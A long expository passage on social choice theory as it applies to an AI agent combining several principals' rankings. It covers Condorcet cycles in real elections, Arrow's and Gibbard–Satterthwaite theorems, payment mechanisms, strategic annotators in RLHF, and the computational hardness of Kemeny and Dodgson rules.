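One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all choose Hutchinson, who also won the official instant-runoff count. Ties aside, these three rules agreed in all 16 of the American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. The differences between them have therefore mattered very little in public elections.

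Barbaro and Kurella reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They took surveys from 59 countries in which people rated parties or candidates, and turned the ratings into rankings. Of the 253 elections they studied, only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle at the top, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They think ideology explains why cycles are so rare. A cycle among three parties requires a fair number of people to rank each of them last, but voters seldom rank the party in the middle last. In the Netherlands in 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist D66 below both of its closest rivals.

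Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that an election with such preferences and an odd number of voters always has a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is much less certain when preferences are less orderly. Only 264 of the 480 artificial elections in that work had one, though the statistical models used weren't meant to resemble real electorates.

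The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Ties are probably one of several reasons for their lower rate of Condorcet winners. Todd and Volić count a poll with a tie for first place as having no Condorcet winner, and ties are much more likely in small groups. If four people choose between two options at random, the chance of a tie is three in eight. The polls with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots on average, compared with about 70,800 in the American elections. Todd and Volić don't report how many of the polls without a Condorcet winner had ties and how many had cycles, so their figure doesn't show that a quarter of small groups have cyclical preferences.

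The polls also had more options, an average of nine compared with five, and in simulations, having more options consistently makes cycles more likely. The subject of the vote may matter as well. People choosing a film or a name for a project have no obvious equivalent of left and right, but nobody can check whether this matters because the published data omit the titles of the polls and the names of the options. CIVS also randomly removes about 10% of ballots to protect privacy, according to its *Conditions of data release*, which can create or break a tie in a poll with very few voters.

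A primer from the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government argues that an extra rule for cases without a Condorcet winner would rarely be needed. That is right for elections with thousands of voters and a few well-known parties. But an agent acting for six people with a dozen options is more likely to face ties and cycles, as in the polls, and it should tell them how it will handle these before it collects their rankings.

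## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Every rule so far has a fault that some other rule avoids, so it is natural to hope that a cleverer rule would avoid them all. Arrow's theorem shows that this hope fails for one short list of conditions. It concerns social welfare functions, which turn each profile into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

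- Unrestricted domain: the function gives a result for every possible profile. If people can rank options as equal, there are 2,197 profiles for three people and three options.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. If everyone ranks those two the same way in two profiles, the two results must rank them the same way too.
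- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result always follows.

The theorem states that with at least three options and finitely many people, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. Any function that meets the first four therefore has a dictator, and everyone else can affect the result only where the dictator is indifferent.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering, which it violates by producing cycles. The Borda count violates IIA. Suppose one principal ranks four options x, y, z, w, and two others rank them y, x, z, w. Then y has 8 points and x has 7. If the first principal moves y from second place to last, y falls to 6 points and x wins. The collective order of x and y has reversed, even though no principal has changed which of the two they prefer.

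### Why the conditions lead to a dictator

The usual proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose the social ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone outside G prefers y to x. Suppose also that there is a third option, z, that the members of G rank x above y and y above z, and that everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The social ranking then puts x above y by assumption. It puts y above z by Pareto, since everyone prefers y to z, so by transitivity it puts x above z. The people outside G could rank x and z either way, and by IIA the position of y doesn't affect the social ranking of that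 pair, so G is decisive for x over z.

A similar argument, with z above x on every ballot, shows that G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps covers every pair of options, so a group that can prevail against everyone else on a single pair is decisive on all pairs.

Now take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, and consider this profile.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
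|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | x | y | z |
| The other part | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

The whole group prefers y to z, so y ranks above z. If x also ranks above z, the part in the top row has prevailed against everyone else, since nobody outside it prefers x to z. Otherwise x ranks below y, so the part in the second row has prevailed, since nobody outside it prefers y to x. By the previous argument, whichever part prevailed is decisive on all pairs.

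The Pareto condition makes the set of all people decisive. We can split this set repeatedly, each time keeping a decisive part, until only one person is left, who is a dictator. The theorem requires a finite number of people because with infinitely many the splitting might never end.

### When preferences lie on a line

The profile in that table produces a Condorcet cycle, so one way around Arrow's theorem is to find settings where such profiles don't arise. Arrow required a result for every profile because we usually choose a rule before we know people's preferences. If we know something about those preferences in advance, the rule only has to work for the profiles that could occur.

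Single-peaked preferences are the best-known case. Suppose five people who share an office have such preferences about its temperature, with favourites of 17, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. Three of them prefer 20 degrees to anything warmer, and three prefer it to anything colder, so it is the Condorcet winner. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of people, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. Majority rule then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Exaggerating a preference also does not move the median, which stays at 20 if the person who wants 25 degrees asks for 30.

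Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the Condorcet cycle is not single-peaked, however its three options are arranged on a line. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but in the cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

An even number of people causes a smaller problem. If one person ranks mild, warm, cold and another ranks cold, mild, warm, then warm ties with cold and cold ties with mild, yet both people prefer mild to warm. Hervé Moulin's remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. An agent with two or four principals could do this. But the phantom can settle the choice between the two middle favourites, so the agent should fix the phantom's ranking before it sees any ballots.

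The median result doesn't extend to choices with more than one dimension. Suppose three principals have to decide how much to spend on roads and schools. Each possible budget is a point on a plane, and we assume that each principal prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. If the three ideals form a triangle, every budget loses a majority vote to some other budget. No point lies on all three lines through the triangle's sides, so every budget is off at least one of them. Moving the budget straight towards that line brings it closer to the ideals of the two principals on the line, so they will vote for the change.

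In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, in spatial problems like this, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get almost any result. The agent could take the median on each issue separately, but a majority would still prefer some other budget. The answer can also change if the agent divides the question differently, say into total spending and the share for schools.

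Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence, published by Christian List and colleagues in 2013, that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. They don't have to agree on the best temperature, only that temperature is what they are choosing. An agent can encourage that kind of agreement but can't count on it.

### Asking for less than a full ranking

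Arrow first defended transitivity as part of rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected that a group isn't a person and needn't have the properties of a rational individual. Arrow later argued, more practically, that the result shouldn't depend on the path by which the group reaches it. But Charles Plott showed in 1973 that this requires only strict preferences to be transitive. Ties needn't be, so x could tie with y, and y with z, while x ranks above z.

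This weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but the rules it allows are unattractive. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, written in 1969, Gibbard (2014) showed that each of them is a "liberum veto oligarchy". Each rule has a group of oligarchs such that x ranks above y whenever they all prefer x, and never when any one of them prefers y. The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where a single member could block a decision.

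The proof adapts the one for Arrow's theorem. Take two decisive groups. Let the people in both groups rank x, y, z. Those only in the first rank z, x, y, those only in the second rank y, z, x, and everyone else ranks z, y, x. The first group puts x above y and the second puts y above z, so x ranks above z. But only the people in both groups prefer x to z, so the overlap is decisive. The smallest decisive group therefore lies inside all the others, and its members are the oligarchs. Nobody can override an oligarch, because the people who did so would form a decisive group without that oligarch.

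If the agent treats its principals equally, they must all be oligarchs. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, voters disagree about every pair of options, so all five options would tie. Leaving disputed pairs unranked instead of tied still results in an oligarchy.

A still weaker requirement is that the collective ranking be acyclic, meaning that strict preferences never go round in a circle. This guarantees that at least one option has nothing ranked above it, but here too somebody often has a veto.

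| Principal | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x | y | z |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |
| 4 | z | w | x | y |

Three of the four principals prefer w to x, three prefer x to y, three prefer y to z, and three prefer z to w, with a different principal disagreeing each time. If no principal has a veto, all four majorities prevail and the group's ranking is cyclic. The same construction works whenever there are at least as many options as people. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that in such cases, any neutral and monotonic rule that satisfies IIA and never produces cycles gives at least one person a veto.

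When there are fewer options than people, a rule can avoid cycles by giving a veto to groups rather than to any one person. If nine people choose among three options, a rule that lets any six overrule the other three can produce a cycle. Requiring seven votes prevents this, but then any three people can block a change. If an agent has six principals and a dozen options, a rule of this kind that treats the principals equally must give each of them a veto to avoid cycles.

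Dropping the Pareto condition helps even less. The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that a function must either follow one person's strict preferences or reverse them if it meets the ordering, domain and IIA conditions and can rank any option above any other on some profile.

### The case for and against IIA

The remaining condition, IIA, is harder to defend than its popularity suggests. It compares profiles in which people have different preferences, but Arrow's own example keeps everyone's preferences fixed and changes only the list of available options. In the example, a candidate dies after the vote, and Arrow argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate.

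Gibbard distinguishes two ideas that the example combines. One is that the choice shouldn't depend on preferences about unavailable options. The other, which Gibbard calls fixity, is that a single collective ranking should determine the choice whichever options are available. An agent could keep the first idea and drop fixity by running a new Borda count on the options that remain. On the 55 ballots, it would choose D from the full list but E if C became unavailable. This looks odd, but it may not matter much for an agent that makes one decision from one list.

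Arrow's second argument was that we can observe people's preferences only among options they could have. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that IIA excludes much more than preferences about unavailable options. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would be sensible to compare Gore with Bush without asking how voters felt about Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also forbids using their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

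IIA can also prevent a rule from taking fairness into account, as an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey shows. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither would rather have the other's basket, the division is free of envy, which many people would count in its favour when comparing it with another division. But checking for envy requires knowing how Ann and Bob rank the present division against one with the baskets swapped. The swapped division is a third option, so under IIA, those rankings can't affect the comparison.

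In 1952 the economist Ian Little raised a more radical objection. He asked why, if people's tastes change, the new collective ranking should resemble the old one at all, since only one profile is ever real. Some versions of the theorem use a single profile, but they replace IIA with a strong form of neutrality, under which two pairs of options must get the same treatment if people's preferences over them follow the same pattern. For example, if a rich person and a poor person each want more money, the agent could not favour a transfer from rich to poor unless it also favoured a transfer from poor to rich in the reverse case. An agent that cares about facts other than preferences has good reason to reject this condition.

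The remaining arguments for IIA are practical. Under rules that violate it, spoilers can change the result, and people can be tempted to misreport their preferences, as the principal who moved y to last place might have done.

### Counting the options in between

The economist Eric Maskin wants to keep the protection against spoilers without the rest of IIA. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that a ranking contains some evidence about how strongly people feel, and that IIA forces us to ignore it. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Under Borda, x has 145 points, y has 110 and z has 45. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, y has 155 points and overtakes x. This violates IIA, but Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, because those voters now seem to prefer x to y less strongly.

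The argument assumes an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options, so every way of assigning a given set of three utilities to them is equally likely. Of any three different numbers, the highest and the lowest are further apart than either is from the middle one. So if somebody ranks z between x and y, the expected gap in utility between x and y is larger than if z is above or below both. For example, if the utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 1/2 when z is in between and 1/4 when it isn't.

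Maskin's modified IIA lets the collective ranking of x and y depend only on which of the two each person prefers and how many options that person places between them. Borda satisfies this condition because those facts determine how many more points a ballot gives to x than to y. Plurality violates it, as one of Maskin's examples shows. In the example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins, even though they still rank Kasich immediately above Trump. Instant runoff and the two-round runoff also violate modified IIA.

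Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous social welfare function that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness are May's conditions, extended to more than two options. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top option also comes top when the groups pool their votes. This condition is much weaker than reinforcement, and even instant runoff satisfies it.

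The Condorcet cycle shows how these conditions lead to Borda. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x, and a third rank z, x, y. By anonymity and neutrality, all three options must tie. Voters with the first and third rankings both put x immediately above y, so under modified IIA they are interchangeable when we compare x with y. So x and y must tie whenever exactly a third of voters rank y, z, x and the rest hold either of the other two rankings. By positive responsiveness, x is ahead if the y, z, x share is smaller than a third, and y is ahead if it is larger. Borda gives the same result because y leads x by two points on each y, z, x ballot and x leads y by one point on each of the others. Maskin uses ranking consistency and continuity to extend the argument to profiles that mix all six rankings.

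With three options, ranking consistency is needed to single out the Borda rule. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed a different rule that meets the other conditions. It divides the six possible rankings into two families, one for each direction in which the three options can form a cycle. It then multiplies the Borda points from each family by the sum of 2 and that family's share of the voters.

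Suppose that 19 of 31 people put x one place above y, eight put y two places above x, and four put y one place above x. Borda puts y ahead by a point. The first 27 people belong to one family and favour x by three points overall, while the last four belong to the other and favour y by four. Multiplying these margins by about 2.87 and 2.13 respectively makes x the winner by roughly 8.6 to 8.5. The rule is unattractive because it gives extra weight to ballots from the larger family, but it shows that modified IIA and May's conditions aren't enough to single out Borda.

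For four or more options, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, by Gendler (2024), proves that unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality leave only Borda, Borda in reverse, and a rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding Pareto leaves only Borda. The proof doesn't use ranking consistency, and it covers any finite number of voters, whereas Maskin's needs a continuum of them. Borda sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner, so anyone who insists on electing Condorcet winners must reject modified IIA as well as the original IIA.

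There are good reasons to reject it. Maskin justifies the observer's ignorance by noting that society often chooses a rule before it knows the options, but people can also add options after they know the rule. In the earlier example of clones, adding a copy of y let y overtake x under Borda. The copy lay between y and x on the ballots of y's supporters, and modified IIA allows a rule to treat this as a sign of strong feeling, even though it shows only that somebody made a copy. Maskin's claim that modified IIA prevents spoilers covers cases where voters move a rival from the bottom of their ballots to the top, not cases where somebody adds a copy. The case for Borda is therefore much stronger when the principals can't influence the list of options.

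The Borda count also involves comparing different people's preferences. One person who puts x two places above y exactly cancels two people who put y one place above x. Maskin's conditions together imply this comparison, though none of them mentions comparisons between people. Somebody with much more at stake than the others could fairly object to it.

### What the theorem says about collective decisions

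Riker's 1982 attack on the idea of a popular will is partly right. Reasonable rules choose different options on the 55 ballots even though there is a Condorcet winner, so the principals' rankings don't determine a collective will until someone chooses a rule. But Arrow's theorem shows only that every non-dictatorial rule violates some condition on some profile, and nearly all the public elections researchers have examined have a Condorcet winner. Riker's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a genuine popular will must satisfy IIA, and the arguments for that are weak.

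Sen's diagnosis is that rankings contain too little information, but adding more helps only if it can be compared between people. Sen proved that an impossibility remains even when everyone reports a cardinal utility for each option, unless the agent can compare one person's utilities with another's. Ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, as long as "good" means the same thing to everyone. If people's standards might differ widely, a similar impossibility holds. Sen's diagnosis therefore mainly helps an agent that can find out how much its principals have at stake, rather than only how they rank the options.

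An agent with only rankings can still compare rules by how badly each one violates the conditions it can't fully meet. Sana (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, scored rules from 0 to 1 on how far they respect IIA and, separately, unanimity on a given profile. Borda consistently scored highest on both measures, across more than 1,000 sets of ballots from Scottish local elections and in artificial elections. However, the Scottish parties weren't choosing their candidates to exploit a Borda count, so these scores may overstate how well Borda would do in settings where principals can propose their own options.

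## When people misreport their preferences

Principals who know how an agent will combine their rankings may get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, D wins the Borda count by 136 points to E's 134. If one of the 12 principals who rank the options B, E, D, C, A reports E, B, C, A, D instead, then E gains one point and D loses two. E now wins by 135 to 134, which is better for this principal, who prefers E to D.

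This lie did the group little harm, since E is the Condorcet winner. Something similar can happen in the lunch example from Brandt and colleagues. Under plurality, the three Germans can pretend that wine is their favourite, so the group gets wine instead of the Germans' last choice, milk.

But other people can lie too. Suppose all 55 principals realise that D and E are the front-runners, and each moves the one they prefer to the top of their ballot and the other to the bottom. C now wins with 131 points, against 112 for E and 108 for D, although 34 of the 55 prefer both D and E to C. An agent that saw only these ballots could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

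### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more options is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person's favourite always wins (as stated in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026).

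One proof turns a strategyproof voting rule into a social welfare function and then applies Arrow's theorem. Suppose the rule picks x, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving any option from below x to above it. The rule must still pick x. If it switched to an option ranked above x on the old ballot, a voter whose true ranking was the old one would gain by submitting the new ballot. If it switched to an option ranked below x on the old ballot, that option would still be below x on the new one, so a voter whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old ballot.

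It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first, because it wins in some profile and raising it to the top of every ballot can't make it lose. Also, if everyone puts x and y in the top two places, one of them wins. If some z won instead, we could move x to the top of every ballot without moving anything past z. Then z would still win even though everyone ranked x first, which contradicts the first result.

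We can now build a collective ranking by comparing options in pairs. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping their order, and the one the rule picks ranks higher. This method satisfies Pareto, and it satisfies IIA because rearranging the options below the top two doesn't change the winner. It also can't produce a cycle among x, y and z. If we move all three to the top, the rule picks one of them, and that option still wins when either of the others drops to third place, so it beats both.

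By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator. The option that the original rule picks always comes first in this ranking, because it still wins when we move it and any rival to the top of every voter's ranking. So the original rule always picks the dictator's favourite.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that somebody can gain by lying for some combination of preferences, and it doesn't apply to every case. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by lying. With three or more, the theorem assumes that any combination of preferences is possible, and it doesn't cover rules that involve payments or rules that use chance, such as following the ballot of a randomly chosen voter.

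A voter who wants to manipulate the result also needs to know a good deal about the other ballots. The Borda voter above had to know that D was ahead of E by only two points. An agent can therefore make lying harder by keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted, though a few principals who know each other well may be able to guess one another's votes. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters. According to Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, Borda was relatively easy for networks with limited information to manipulate, and instant runoff was relatively hard. For some rules, finding a successful lie is also computationally hard in the worst case.

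### Medians and phantom voters

Good strategyproof rules exist when preferences are single-peaked. If the agent set the shared office's thermostat to the average of the five favourite temperatures, 20.6 degrees, the person who wants 25 could get it by asking for 47. The median is strategyproof, since this person could lower it by lying but not raise it.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that other rules share this property. Suppose n people with single-peaked preferences each report only their favourite point. A rule that treats them equally and satisfies the Pareto condition is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of their n reports and n − 1 fixed "phantom" reports. With five people, putting two of the four phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Putting all four at 21 degrees gives 21 unless all five people want it warmer or all five want it colder.

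These generalised medians let an agent favour a status quo without giving anyone a reason to lie. If everyone loses the same amount of welfare for each degree away from their favourite temperature, the ordinary median also maximises total welfare, so removing the incentive to lie doesn't reduce welfare. But the median doesn't account for how strongly each person is affected, so someone whose illness makes the cold painful counts no more than someone who barely notices it.

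### Paying for influence

If principals can pay money, an agent can take account of how much they care. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each principal tells the agent what every option is worth to them. The agent picks the option with the highest total value and charges each principal the amount by which their participation reduces the total value that the others receive.

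| | x | y | z | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Principal 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Principal 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 90 | 40 |

The agent picks z, although it is nobody's favourite. Without principal 1, it would have picked y, which is worth 80 to the other two. They get only 60 from z, so principal 1 pays 20. Without principal 2, it would have picked x, which gives the others 70 instead of 50, so principal 2 also pays 20. Principal 3 doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

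Principal 1 could get x by claiming that it is worth 100, but would then have to pay 70, because the others would get 10 from x when they could have had 80 from y. Since x is really worth 60 to principal 1, the lie would lose 10, while telling the truth gains 30 − 20 = 10. In general, a principal's net gain is the total value of the chosen option to everyone, minus an amount that the principal can't affect. An honest report makes the agent maximise that total.

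VCG has three well-known problems. One is that the budget doesn't balance, since the agent collects 40 here. If it shares the money among the principals, they may gain by changing their reports to increase the refund. If it keeps the money, it profits from disagreement among the people it serves. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, when people can have any values, no strategyproof scheme both maximises total value and always balances the budget.

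Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose principals 2 and 3 agree to each add 100 to their reported value for y. The agent picks y, and neither of them pays anything, because the agent would still have picked y if either one had been absent. Their net gains rise from 20 each to 50 and 30, while principal 1 gets nothing and the total value falls from 90 to 80. One person who can register under two names can do the same alone.

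VCG also measures value by what people will pay. A rich principal may offer 60 for an outcome that matters less to them than the outcome a poor principal offers 10 for, so VCG solves the problem of comparing people's welfare only if money matters about equally to everyone. Some principals may not have enough cash to pay.

Quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl have promoted, is a simpler scheme for yes/no questions. Principals buy votes, and n votes cost n² units, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. If everyone expects each extra vote to have the same small chance of deciding the result, they buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake wins. But the scheme isn't strategyproof, because the best number to buy depends on how close the vote will be. Collusion is also easy, because two people can buy five votes each for a total of 50, while one person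 who buys ten pays 100. Giving everyone the same number of tokens instead of using money removes the advantage of wealth, but a token is worth less to someone who cares about many other questions.

### Learning from what people do

An agent can also learn preferences by watching people act. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the total payoff of several people but doesn't initially know what they want. The people first demonstrate their preferences through their actions, and the robot then acts for all of them. These demonstrations work like ballots, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies if people care little about the demonstrations themselves.

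In one simulation, two people each took a path through a five-by-six grid, and a robot inferred a single set of preferences from both paths. When the two had fairly similar tastes, the second person did best by taking the path they liked most. But when the first person cared about something entirely different, the second did better by taking a path that exaggerated their own tastes.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a similar problem in 2016. It learned from Twitter users, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for their writers.

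Their proposed solution, a "collegial mechanism", relies on losses of this kind. In the simplest case, each person takes one action and the robot then takes one. All payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, and people give their own action β times as much weight as the robot's. A person loses at least β by choosing anything but their best action, and can gain at most M by influencing the robot. If β is greater than M, people should therefore act honestly, however the robot uses what it sees. If payoffs needn't be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best payoff and a lower one.

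Even a small loss from misreporting can discourage it. Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If the other two vote for your second and third choices, voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie with an expected utility of 1/3. You do better by switching to your second choice if it is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is the case for one third of all possible utility functions. If you also receive the option you vote for once, as you would if you voted by demonstrating it, the proportion falls to one ninth.

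In the grid simulation, however, the second person became honest only when β was above about 100. This is a serious limitation because the robot may act many times after a short demonstration, which makes β small. The mechanism therefore works worst for an agent whose later decisions matter much more to people than anything they do while it is learning.

Honest demonstrations also reveal only people's favourites. If one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle action has the highest total value, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding each person only for actions they haven't already chosen, so that they go through their whole ranking in order. With m actions, the robot then achieves total welfare within a factor on the order of √(m log m) of the best possible.

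### Annotators with an agenda

People who rate the outputs of AI models usually face no penalty for misreporting their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's responses, then train the model to score well on it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that fitting the reward function can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that is easy to manipulate.

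In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features of a response. In one example, two annotators each care about a different feature. Response a has half a unit of both features, while response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both annotators report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for a falls to 0.5, and a system that maximises total reward chooses b. In the worst case, a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

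Preventing misreporting completely can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 20% with five annotators. A dictator's favourite response might be worthless to everyone else, while another response is worth nearly as much to each of the k annotators as the favourite is to the dictator.

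They avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, which splits one complicated choice into a separate choice along a line for each feature. Their method estimates every annotator's feature weights and takes the median for each feature, while allowing for errors in the estimates. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). With k annotators, the welfare loss is on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), so it approaches zero with enough annotators and far more comparisons from each. This requires the median weight to be close to the average, which may not be true if a minority cares intensely about something that everyone else ignores. The assumption that features can be adjusted independently is also strong, since making a response more thorough usually makes it longer.

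Payments are another way to discourage misreporting. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted VCG for groups, such as the hospitals in a city, that share the cost of fine-tuning one language model. Without payments, a group whose scores are all positive but not all equal can always gain by understating the score of its least favourite response. With VCG payments, honesty is always a group's best strategy, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it had no model and paid nothing. If a group's scores are measured with errors of at most ε, lying about them gains each member at most 2ε. Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for every group, although some approximations need less computation.

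Sun and colleagues tested this on versions of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. Overstating a group's size or exaggerating its preferences produced a model the group liked better, but the payments rose by more than the benefit. The test covered only two kinds of lie and did not include collusion, to which ordinary VCG is very vulnerable.

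Another approach is to ignore how strongly annotators feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses between two responses to each of many queries. If a separate vote settles each query, and extra votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it, nobody can gain by lying. An annotator's vote on one query affects only that query, and the most they can do for the response they prefer is vote for it. Ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the mix of queries is the same in use as in training.

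This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed to be manipulable are ones that estimate how strong each annotator's preferences are. Real annotators are also less consistent than this limiting case assumes. Someone who slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but would have more influence by choosing it every time.

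Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real human choices to estimate how much total welfare would be lost by requiring strategyproofness. They compared the rule that follows a randomly chosen person on each query with the model that maximises total welfare.

| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
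| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a driverless car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is largest where people disagree most. In theory, it can be far larger when a small group cares a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. These figures also depend on the assumption that everyone would have been honest under the welfare-maximising method, so they measure what an agent gives up if nobody was going to lie. Accepting that loss makes more sense when the principals are rival organisations with a lot at stake than when they are annotators who will never use the model.

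## What can be computed, and how fast

An agent also has to be able to work out the result. This is easy under most voting rules. With 20 options, for example, comparing every pair takes 190 majority votes. The Kemeny rule is harder because its result is the best of all possible rankings. There are 120 rankings of 5 options, 3,628,800 of 10 and about 2.4 quintillion of 20. A computer that checked a billion rankings a second would need 77 years for 20 options and more than 1,600 years for 21.

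These numbers show only that checking every ranking is slow. If the majorities contain no cycle, as on Malkevitch's 55 ballots, the Kemeny ranking follows them. It is harder to determine whether some other method is fast on every profile.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a proposed proof of a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a ranking that overrules at most a given number of the voters' pairwise preferences?" is in NP, because anyone who sees the ranking can count the preferences it overrules. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem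 has a fast method. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that this question about Kemeny rankings is NP-hard.

Finding the winner can be harder still. Charles Dodgson's rule picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Peyton Young proposed a similar rule that counts removed ballots instead of swaps. Under Dodgson's rule, a list of ten swaps that make an option x the Condorcet winner proves that x needs at most ten. Proving that x wins also requires showing that no rival needs fewer swaps than x, and there is no obvious short proof of that.

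This difficulty corresponds to a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. For Dodgson's rule, the batch contains one question for each pairing of an option with a number of swaps, namely whether that many swaps would be enough for that option. With 55 principals and 20 options, the batch contains 20,900 questions. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) reports that finding the winner under the Dodgson, Young or Kemeny rule is as hard as any problem in this class.

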